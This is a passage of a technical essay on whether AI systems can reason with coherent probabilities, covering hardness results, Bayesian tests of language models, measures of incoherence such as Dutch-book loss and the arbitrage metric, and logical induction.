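An AI might hope to do better by training for one particular pattern of links between variables, as a medical AI would if diseases and findings were always linked in the same way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' result, that inference is hard for some choice of probabilities on any pattern with high treewidth, rules this out as a general solution. Their proof assumes that P/poly doesn't contain NP, so it also covers methods that receive advice about the pattern. (It also relied on a conjecture about graphs, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved.)

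Like the earlier hardness theorems, these results leave open how well a network does on typical questions or on problems of a particular size.

Training can fail even with unlimited correct examples. An engineer can multiply pairs of large primes to generate as many examples as he likes, then train a network to recover the primes from each product. If this worked for numbers as large as those in RSA keys, anyone with enough compute could break the encryption. The Karp-Lipton theorem doesn't rule out such a network, because factoring is probably not NP-complete, but nobody is publicly known to have trained one.

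### Is learning itself too hard?

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claimed to have proved a much broader limit, that creating human-like AI by learning from examples is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) explains and disputes their argument.

Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably at least slightly more often than one that picks its behaviour at random. This is a very weak requirement, so if she can't meet it, nobody can build a convincing imitation of a person this way.

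They prove that the task is intractable by showing that a fast way to do it would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, Dr. Ingenia receives examples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit. She knows that either a short, fast program can predict the single digit every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and she must find out which. If she had a fast way to learn from any examples, she could run it on these and test whether the resulting program beats a coin toss.

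Guerzhoy mainly objects that this reduction needs a method that can learn from any examples a computer can quickly generate, whereas the claim is about examples of human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Someone choosing a chess move, for instance, follows the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether that problem is easy.

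He also points out that nothing in the proof is specific to people. The same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although programs have done this since 2012. They would even "prove" that no program can learn to tell whether an image is brighter than a certain level.

One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message, and nobody could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes easier if the examples include the intermediate steps, and that leaving them out makes the problem unnatural. He thinks anyone taking this approach would also have to show that the hard part is interesting in itself. A successful proof would have to deal with inductive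 bias too, which is the tendency of each learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than a method with no such tendency would.

The objection is a good reason to reject the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy accepts that the objection doesn't show that human-like AI can be learned. Coherence raises a similar question about which cases matter. Whether an AI can learn to reason consistently depends on how much structure its questions share, and no theorem about arbitrary examples can settle how much they share.

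### Do trained systems update like Bayesians?

Engineers can choose the beliefs they want a network to learn. A prior-fitted network trains on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior, which is a probability distribution over the ways the data might arise. Suppose each data set is a series of flips of a coin, and every bias of the coin is equally likely. The network sees some flips and predicts the next. Among all the simulated coins that gave three heads in their first four flips, two thirds of the fifth flips are heads. The network therefore gets the best average score by giving heads a probability of 2/3, which is the answer from Bayes' rule, although the rule is not given to it during training.

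Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues used this approach for TabPFN, a network for small tables of data that they introduced in 2022. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new table in about a second without further training. They also designed it so that the order of the table's rows cannot affect its predictions, which removes one kind of incoherence completely without extra computation per question. How close the network gets to the right answer still depends on its amortization gap and on whether real tables resemble the artificial ones.

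Language models learn to predict text, and nobody chooses a prior for them. They can still pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, and several researchers have proposed that they do this by approximate Bayesian reasoning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this proposal on six models, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

Their example is a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to simulate the rest. The order of the patients doesn't matter and simulating them adds no information about the drug, so the model's average prediction should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. If it differs, the model violates what statisticians call the martingale property, and its predictions cannot come from Bayesian reasoning that treats the order of the patients as irrelevant.

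An exploiter can make money from such a violation. Suppose an agent gives each of the next two patients a 0.5 chance of recovery. If the first recovers, it will raise its credence for the second to 0.9, and if not, lower it to 0.3. These average 0.6 instead of 0.5. The exploiter pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second patient recovers. He also charges the agent 30 cents for a ticket that pays 60 cents if the first patient recovers. If the first patient recovers, he pays out 60 cents and sells the $1 ticket back to the agent for 90 cents. If not, he pays nothing and sells it back for 30 cents. He makes 10 cents either way.

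In their simplest test, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 flips of a simulated coin that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average outcome drifted as the continuations went on, and whether each generated flip was as informative about later flips as about the next one. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian model that initially treated every bias as equally likely.

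With continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model. The main exception was GPT-4, on two of the three coins. Violations were more common with 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test in ordinary language about patients who have a symptom and may have a disease.

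Occasional errors can't explain all of this. A model that errs on 1% of steps will make at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers, but still found violations.

A Bayesian also becomes more certain at a predictable rate as data accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest version of GPT-3 and the small model Mistral came closest to the right rate. GPT-3 also did better on the coin tests than the newer GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had extra training to follow instructions. If so, training a model for one purpose can damage the consistency it has already learned.

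These tests used small artificial data sets and models that are now several generations old. But Li and colleagues found in 2026 that at least two newer systems, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, still fail even simpler coherence checks.

### Training for consistency

Engineers could also directly train a model to be consistent. For example, they could ask it for the probabilities of a strike and of no strike, and penalize it by the squared difference between their sum and 1. If it answers 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.04. Lowering both answers by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, removes the penalty.

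This doesn't make the answers more accurate. If the true probability of a strike is 0.7, the adjustment made the first answer worse. A model could also avoid every penalty of this kind by answering 0.5 to every question. Training therefore also needs to reward accuracy, for instance by scoring the model's forecasts against what happened.

It also matters which relations the penalty covers. With 1,000 statements, there are about 166 million groups of three, so training can include only a sample of them. A model that passes every check on pairs of statements can still be incoherent, as in the example of the host with three quarrelling guests.

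Another option, which Falck and colleagues suggest, is to train language models towards ideal Bayesian behaviour before release. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried something like this in 2025. They had language models recommend flights to a user over several rounds, and the models failed to learn the user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires. They then trained the models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian program. The models got better at recommending flights, and also hotels and products in an online shop, which they had not been trained on.

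This is encouraging evidence that learned updating can carry over to a new subject. However, all these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so success at them doesn't show that a model will follow a different kind of rule, such as that the probabilities of exclusive labels must add up to 1. Jev's probabilities came much closer to adding up correctly for a statement and its negation than for three exclusive labels, which suggests that a model can have one kind of consistency without another.

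The image experiments give another reason for caution, since the inference networks did worse on new images, even ones from the same collection as the training images. A fair test of consistency training would leave one kind of relation out of training entirely and then check whether the model respects it. If training didn't cover a relation, an AI can still correct its answers during use, as a method called ArbitrageForecaster does for language models' forecasts, but this takes extra computation on every question.

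## How is partial incoherence measured, and is less of it always better?

An AI is incoherent if its credences in a port strike and in no strike add up to 1.01, and also if they add up to 1.9. But an exploiter who sells the AI a ticket on each outcome, priced at the AI's credence and paying $1 if that outcome happens, makes 1 cent in the first case and 90 cents in the second. An AI without enough computing power for full coherence needs a degree of incoherence, which measures how far its credences are from coherent, to decide which inconsistencies to repair and whether a partial repair is worth the computation.

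### Guaranteed loss per dollar staked

The guaranteed loss from a Dutch book can't measure incoherence by itself, because doubling every bet doubles the loss without changing the agent's credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The degree of incoherence is the highest ratio that any set of bets can reach.

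Their example is an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation. An exploiter sells it x tickets on the statement and y on the negation, each paying $1. The agent pays 0.6(x + y) dollars and gets back at most the larger of x and y. Its guaranteed loss per ticket is highest when x and y are equal. With one of each, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents. The degree of incoherence depends on what we divide this by:

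| Measure of the stakes | Amount | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of both tickets | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| Face value of the largest bet | $1.00 | 0.20 |
| Most the agent could lose on each bet, added up | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| Most the exploiter could lose on each bet, added up | $0.80 | 0.25 |

The choice of divisor matters more when the agent has many inconsistencies. Suppose it makes the same mistake about 1,000 unrelated statements, so an exploiter can make $200 on tickets with a total face value of $2,000. If we divide by the total, the degree is still 0.10, which measures how much an exploiter can earn per dollar staked. If we divide by the largest bet, the degree rises from 0.20 to 200, which measures how much the agent could lose if it accepted one bet on every statement.

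Dividing an agent's guaranteed loss by the most it could lose has a stranger effect. An agent with a credence of 0.01 in an impossible statement will pay 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It is certain to lose the whole cent, so its degree of incoherence is 1. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in the same statement also has a degree of 1. Dividing by the ticket's $1 face value instead gives 0.01 and 0.5, which is more sensible.

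*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses a similar ratio for incoherence over time. It shows that, if the bets limit the agent's liability, an exploiter can be certain of taking at most D / (1 + D) of the agent's wealth. For a yes-or-no question, D is the gap between the agent's current credence and the average credence it expects to have later. In the earlier drug trial example, the agent's credence that the second patient would recover was 0.5, but its later credences averaged 0.6. The gap is 0.1, so an exploiter could be certain of taking up to about 9% of its wealth.

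### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

We can also measure incoherence by how much the agent would have to change its credences to become coherent. The agent with credence 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation could change both to 0.5. The largest change is 0.1 and the total change is 0.2, matching the first two numbers in the table.

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that this holds in general for unconditional credences. If the stakes add up to at most $1, the highest guaranteed loss equals the smallest possible value of the largest change. If each bet has a stake of at most $1, the highest guaranteed loss equals the smallest possible total change.

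To see why the loss can't be higher, suppose an agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than 0.1. At the coherent prices, any set of bets has at least one outcome in which the exploiter makes no profit. The original prices are better for him by at most 10 cents per dollar staked, so he makes at most that much in that outcome. The duality theorem of linear optimization implies that some set of bets reaches this limit.

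Different distance measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose another agent has a credence of 0.32 in each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It could become coherent by lowering each credence to 0.25, so its largest change is 0.07 and its total change is 0.28. This agent is less incoherent than the agent with two credences of 0.6 when measured by the largest change, but more incoherent when measured by the total change.

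Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider distances that give large changes extra weight. If we add up the squares of the changes, the two agents' totals are almost equal, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. Hess and Levine also apply the Kullback-Leibler divergence to each credence, which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1.

### The arbitrage metric

Credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation add up to 1.1, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, but the second error seems worse, because a credence of 0.89 in the statement implies 0.11 in its negation, which is eleven times the agent's actual credence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces an arbitrage metric that reflects this difference.

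The arbitrage metric is the highest profit that an exploiter can guarantee by moving the agent's prices. It treats the agent as a logarithmic market maker, which moves its price after every trade. Someone who moves the price of a statement from a to p gains ln(p/a) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) dollars if it is false.

Suppose the agent has a credence of a in a statement and b in its negation. We can work out the exploiter's best trade as follows:

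1. He moves the price of the statement to p and the price of the negation to 1 − p. The new prices must add up to 1, or he could trade again and make a further sure profit.
2. If the statement is true, he makes ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)), which equals 2 ln(p/√(a(1 − b))).
3. If it is false, he makes ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b), which equals 2 ln((1 − p)/√((1 − a)b)).
4. Raising p increases his profit if the statement is true and reduces it if the statement is false. His guaranteed profit is therefore highest when the two are equal, which happens when p = √(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).
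5. Putting this p into step 2 gives the metric:

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With credences of 0.5 and 0.6, the exploiter moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about $0.01 either way. With 0.5 and 0.51, he makes about $0.0001. With 0.89 and 0.01, he makes $0.057, more than five times as much as with 0.5 and 0.6.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.51 is a tenth of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, but the profit is only a hundredth as large, because the price moves against the exploiter as he sells. With 0.5 and 0.6, he starts by making 10 cents per pair of tickets, but his profit per pair falls to zero once he has sold a fifth of a pair. He averages 5 cents per pair, so he makes 1 cent in total. If the gap is a tenth as large, he sells a tenth as many pairs at a tenth of the profit per pair. When one credence is 0.5 and the other is 0.5 + d, the metric is −ln(0.5 + √(0.25 − d²)), which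 is close to d² if d is small.

An agent that sells or buys a fixed number of tickets at a fixed price doesn't have this protection. If it accepts one ticket on each statement, a gap of 0.1 costs it 10 cents and a gap of 0.01 costs it 1 cent. So the way an agent trades partly determines how quickly its loss shrinks as it becomes more coherent.

Paleka and colleagues count a forecaster as failing a consistency check only when the metric is at least 0.01, because a language model's answers to the same question vary between runs. They propose a second metric, which compares an inconsistency with the random error of a forecaster that draws samples.

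### Why moving towards coherence can help

The arbitrage metric also measures accuracy. Forecasting competitions often use the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The exploiter's profit in steps 2 and 3 equals the amount this penalty would fall if the agent adopted his prices as its credences. An agent with a metric of 0.01 can therefore reduce its penalty by 0.01 whatever happens.

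Similar results hold for any proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true credences. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that each such rule has a matching distance, and that the coherent credences nearest to an incoherent set by that distance always score better than the incoherent set. Under the squared penalty, which is one such rule, an agent with credence 0.6 in both a statement and its negation has a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true. With 0.5 in each, the penalty is 0.50.

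Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel show, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), that an agent can become more accurate without becoming fully coherent. Certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, such as moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences and stopping anywhere along it. If the agent changes both of its credences from 0.6 to 0.55, its penalty falls to 0.505, and an exploiter who sells it one ticket on each makes 10 cents instead of 20.

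Geometry explains why this works for the squared penalty. If we treat a list of credences as a point in space, the penalty is the square of its distance from the point that represents the truth. The coherent lists form a solid shape whose corners are the possible truths. Moving an incoherent list straight towards the nearest coherent one brings it closer to every point in the shape, including whichever corner turns out to be the truth.

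This supports spending computing power on partial coherence, because the agent benefits before it is fully coherent. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes Staffel's wider result that there is always some small move towards coherence that makes an agent both more accurate and less exploitable, although he thinks her argument needs a small change.

Whether becoming more coherent improves accuracy depends on how the credences change. An agent with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain could become perfectly coherent by switching to 0.1 and 0.9, but if it rains, its squared penalty would rise from 0.05 to 1.62. De Bona and Staffel describe reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy as compatible but not equivalent aims.

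### Repairs that do harm

Even moving to the nearest coherent credences can make an important answer worse, because the guarantee covers only the total penalty. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example that we can adapt to a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster always knows whether it will rain, so its credence in rain is either 0 or 1. Its credence in no rain is always 0.5. Both credences are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen, but they add up to 1.5 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry ones.

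If a forecaster gives a credence of 1 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.75 and 0.25. When it rains, switching to them lowers the total penalty from 0.25 to 0.125, but someone who uses only the answer about rain now has a forecast of 0.75 instead of a perfect one.

Repairing one inconsistency can also increase total incoherence. Suppose the shipping firm has a credence of 0.6 in a strike and in each of two contract statements that describe the same strike in different words, but a credence of 0.5 in no strike. An exploiter who can trade one $1 ticket on each statement can make a sure profit of 10 cents by selling the firm a ticket on a strike and a ticket on no strike.

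The firm notices that 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, so it lowers its credence in the first wording of the strike claim to 0.5 and leaves the other two wordings at 0.6. The exploiter can now buy a ticket on the first wording from the firm for 50 cents and sell the firm a ticket on the second for 60 cents. He can also sell the firm a ticket on the third wording for 60 cents and a ticket on no strike for 50 cents. He makes 20 cents in total, twice as much as before the repair. Lowering the credence in no strike to 0.4 instead would have removed the whole inconsistency.

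### Buying coherence piece by piece

An agent with limited compute might look for the smallest groups of credences that conflict and repair them one at a time. De Bona and Finger give an example of why this can fail. Suppose the firm has these credences:

- A strike, with late cargo: 0.6
- A strike, with cargo on time: 0.5
- A strike: 0.8

Only the first two conflict as a pair, since they can't both be true and their credences add up to 1.1. The firm changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. But this implies that a strike is certain, and the firm's credence in a strike is still 0.8. An exploiter can sell the firm the first two tickets for $1 in total and buy a strike ticket from it for 80 cents, making a sure profit of 20 cents. Before the change, the sure profit was 30 cents, so the firm has removed only a third of its guaranteed loss. It could have removed all of it by changing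 the three credences together, to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9.

De Bona and Finger use this kind of example to prove that no measure of incoherence for precise credences can have all of the following properties:

- It is zero only for coherent credences.
- It changes gradually when the credences change gradually.
- It ignores any credence that isn't part of a smallest conflicting group.

An agent that wants a measure with the first two properties therefore can't always work out how incoherent it is by measuring each of these conflicts separately.

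The same problem affects ArbitrageForecaster, the method that Paleka and colleagues use to correct a language model's forecasts. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The method corrects each answer using only the next one, so the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the correction can reduce the inconsistency further, but it requires more forecasts.

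Repairing all of an agent's credences together takes much more compute. An agent is coherent exactly when its degree of incoherence is zero, so calculating the degree exactly is at least as hard as checking for coherence, which is NP-complete. The agent can instead calculate the degree for a group of its credences. For the measures based on the largest change and the total change, adding credences never lowers the degree, so the group's degree is a lower bound on the degree for the whole set. But reducing the group's degree to zero may increase the incoherence between the group and the agent's other credences. It is therefore safer to start with groups that have few connections to the agent's other beliefs, and to update any credences that depend on the changed ones.

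The agent can also keep its best credences from changing much by giving them more weight. Hess and Levine show how to do this when each credence comes from independent trials. Suppose the firm ran 900 simulations to estimate the probability of a strike and got 0.6, then ran another 100 to estimate the probability of no strike and got 0.5. Strikes happened in 540 of the first set and 50 of the second, or 590 out of 1,000. The most likely coherent credences are therefore 0.59 and 0.41, so the better-supported credence moves by only 0.01. Weighting would also help the forecaster who always knows whether it will rain, if the agent knew which of its two answers to trust.

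A small inconsistency that an agent tolerates may grow. Suppose the firm has a credence of 0.10 in a customs inspection, 0.06 in an inspection that leads to a fine and 0.06 in an inspection that doesn't. The last two should add up to 0.10, so one ticket on each statement costs the firm a sure 2 cents. If an inspection happens, the firm will divide by 0.10, as the usual rule for updating on evidence requires, and have a credence of 0.6 in a fine and 0.6 in no fine. The sure loss is now 20 cents. If there is no inspection, the inconsistency disappears. Boris Babic argues that comparisons of incoherent agents' rationality depend too much on this kind of luck. The firm may spend the least by leaving these credences alone and repairing them only if an inspection happens, before accepting any bets on a fine.

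## Does an agent need to be coherent only against opponents with limited compute?

If the shipping firm's credences about customs fines are slightly inconsistent, an exploiter must find the inconsistency before it can take the firm's money, and finding it takes compute. An agent could therefore aim to have no incoherence that its opponents can find, which takes less compute than full coherence. Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this idea, in which the opponents are human observers. Later researchers formalized it by treating the opponents as computer programs with a limited running time.

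### Coherent as far as humans can tell

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that whatever makes an agent more capable tends to remove incoherence that takes little compute to find, including any that a human could predict. Full coherence would take more compute than any real agent has, though, so the agent will still be somewhat incoherent even if it looks coherent to us.

The agent discussed earlier has credence 0.5 in a theorem, but later has credence 0.7 in the theorem and a helpful lemma together. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a full conjunction fallacy, because the agent never holds both credences at the same moment, but the agent can still lose money. A trader who knows the lemma can buy a $1 ticket on the theorem from the agent for 50 cents, mention the lemma, and then sell the agent a $1 ticket on both statements for 70 cents. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, so the trader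 gains at least 20 cents.

To plan this, the opponent has to know a lemma that the agent hasn't thought of. A human could do it to an agent about as good at mathematics as he is. A far better agent would probably have considered every lemma a human might bring up, so its remaining mistakes of this kind would involve lemmas that no human knows, though another AI might.

Yudkowsky lists several ways the argument could fail:

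- Some predictable incoherence may do the agent no harm, in which case removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of compute.
- The process that makes the agent capable may overlook one particular kind of incoherence, and the agent may not remove it either.
- Engineers may make a system powerful by running known algorithms with a huge amount of compute, while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents.
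- There may be a better theory than probability and expected utility, which humans haven't discovered yet and which an advanced agent would follow instead.

He therefore warns that nobody should rely on a safety plan that fails if the AI turns out to be incoherent.

The claim is hard to test. Anyone can predict that Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels will add up to more than 1, but Yudkowsky could reply that Jev isn't optimized enough. Unless we can say in advance how much optimization is enough, no observed incoherence would count against the argument.

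### What counts as being worse off?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, broadly agreed. It is hard to decide what the agent's preferences are about. If they are about the state of the world at a single moment, such as which city the taxi passenger is in, then the loop of rides is clearly a waste. But limiting preferences to such states rules out many sensible goals. For example, someone who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years can't tell from the state of the world in the last year whether she has succeeded.

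If preferences can be about whole histories instead, these goals make sense, but so does the taxi loop, because the passenger may prefer a history in which it rides in a circle. For any sequence of actions, some utility function ranks that sequence highest, so an observer who sees only the agent's actions can never show that it is incoherent.

A defender of the argument can reply that we should only distinguish between histories when the difference might matter to some person, training process or other optimizer. Nobody cares about the exact order in which a robot twitches, so no utility function of this restricted kind would favour one random order of twitches over all the others. This gives the claim content again, but the content now comes from facts about what people want and what training processes select for, which the coherence theorems don't supply.

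This objection applies less to credences than to preferences. A ticket either pays a dollar or doesn't, so a Dutch book leaves an agent that wants money worse off, whatever else it cares about. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about credences.

### Beliefs as prices

Yudkowsky thought it plausible that advanced agents would strictly follow some limited form of rationality that allows for uncertainty about logic, but he said our understanding of that form had a large gap. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) offered a candidate in *Logical Induction*.

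Ordinary coherence requires an agent to know every logical truth, including the factors of an RSA key and the 87,653rd digit of π. An exploiter could make a Dutch book against anyone unsure of that digit just by calculating it. "Logical Induction" therefore weakens the requirement so that it protects the agent only from exploiters who work within a time limit.

In this setup, the agent publishes a price each day for every sentence on a growing list of logical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price is the agent's credence in that sentence. A slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proven sentences, and the agent's task is to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

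A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at the agent's prices. It must decide in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, a trader that takes n² steps would take 10,000 on day 100 and a million on day 1,000.

On each day, we calculate what a trader's cash and shares would be worth in every world that the list of proven sentences hasn't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken across all days and all such worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader can gain without end while risking only a finite amount.

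Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover takes until day 100 to prove it. A trader buys one share a day. By day 99 it has spent $49.50, and the prover has not yet ruled out that its shares are worthless. From day 100 on, every share it owns is worth a dollar, so it is $50 ahead on day 100 and $5,000 ahead on day 10,000. The trader exploits the agent because its net worth never falls below −$49.50 and has no upper limit.

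A logical inductor is an agent that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This is a much weaker requirement than coherence, which a single sure loss violates. A logical inductor can suffer sure losses repeatedly, as long as no single trader can profit from them without limit.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day it combines many traders into a single large trader, then looks for prices at which the large trader would gain almost nothing. It works as follows:

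1. List every possible program together with every possible polynomial time limit. On day n, use the first n traders on the list. If a program doesn't finish within its limit, it makes no trade.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Reduce the size of each copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in a world that remains possible.
3. Multiply the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b), and add them all up to get the large trader's orders.
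4. Search for prices at which the large trader's orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

To see why such prices exist, suppose two traders have equal weight. One values a sentence at 70 cents and buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, selling if the result is negative. The other values it at 50 cents and buys 30 × (0.5 − p) shares. At 55 cents, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so their trades cancel. In general, the algorithm could raise the price of anything the large trader wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices this adjustment leaves unchanged. At these prices, the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit.

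Brouwer's theorem guarantees a suitable price only if the size of each trade changes smoothly with the price. An example is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more always makes money. A trader whose trades change smoothly must stop buying before it starts selling, so at some price it does nothing.

The large trader gains less than $1 in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1. It loses at most $2, because the copies' budgets, multiplied by their weights, add up to $2. If any trader could gain without limit, so could the large trader, because a copy of that trader with a big enough budget makes up a fixed share of the large trader's orders. So no trader exploits the agent.

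These numbers also limit what any trader can win. While one copy is winning, the others can lose at most $2 of the large trader's money, and the large trader can't be more than $1 ahead. So the copy of trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 10th trader on the list, with a budget of $5, this is $98,304. For the 1,000th, with a budget of $1, it is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. These are only upper limits, but they are so high that the proof gives little information about the size of the loss.

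### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence eventually settles at a limit, and these limits are fully coherent. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. If two sentences can't both be true, but the price of "one or the other" stayed below the sum of their prices, a trader could profit every day by buying the combined share and selling the separate ones.

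A table would also eventually become coherent about provable sentences if it gave every sentence 0 until someone proved it. The more interesting results are about what the agent believes before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long on its nth input that the prover needs far more than n days to confirm it. If the price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 99 cents on day n, a trader could keep buying shares and profit when the proofs arrived. So the agent must learn to give the nth sentence a credence close to 1 by day n.

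It also learns that the three possible outputs are mutually exclusive. The sum of its credences in "the nth output is 0", "the nth output is 1" and "the nth output is 2" approaches 1, even if it has no idea which is correct. Whenever the three prices add up to more than 1, a trader can profit by selling one share of each, without knowing the answer. The same holds for more complicated relationships that a program can list quickly. For example, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the sum of the agent's credences in each group of seven will approach 3.

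If no efficient method predicts the answers better than their frequency does, the agent learns to use that frequency. For digits of π that are too far along to compute, it approaches a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7. This resembles the AI's credence of 0.25 that the smaller prime in an RSA key ends in 7. Ordinary coherence rules out both credences, but logical induction requires the one about π.

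### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these results applies to a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. An AI that operates for 10,000 days could therefore be wildly incoherent on all of them and still satisfy the definition, provided it would have improved later.

We can't fix this by calculating how long the agent needs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence, the day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for 99.9 cents and every higher threshold below $1. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the deadlines, until we found either a proof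 or a missed deadline. No program can do this for arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

The algorithm is also very slow because it finds its prices by trying possibilities one after another. Ten sentences priced in whole cents have about 10²⁰ possible combinations of prices, and the required precision increases every day. To keep traders within their budgets, the algorithm must also find the worst world that the proven sentences allow, which can involve hard satisfiability problems. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory gives no usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

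The algorithm also can't be directed to a particular question. To find out whether a contract is valid, an AI would have to spend compute on forming beliefs about everything else as well.

### Testing advice instead of checking beliefs

A bettor is only one kind of exploiter, and agents make many decisions that don't look like bets. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. In each of a series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

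The traders' place is taken by hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps trying the hypothesis's recommendations, and in these tests the total reward falls further and further short of the total promised.

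Suppose that every day the agent can either take a fixed payment or receive the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The fixed payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent receives the promised amount whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it can't keep rejecting it, and its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, testing this hypothesis will yield 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. By the same reasoning, a hypothesis that promises 0.499 raises that minimum to 0.499, and so on.

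The agent's estimates must therefore approach 0.5 on days when the payment is 0.4, and 0.6 on the other days. Because it can't overestimate in the long run, it has to earn 0.55 on average, which requires choosing the digit when the payment is low and the payment when it is high. Always taking the payment would earn only 0.5.

An agent that follows this theory is also protected from Dutch books in the long run. If an option such as declining every bet always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much. But it has to learn from experience, so it may accept losing bets at first. It also loses some reward through testing, because it must occasionally follow advice that it expects to be bad.

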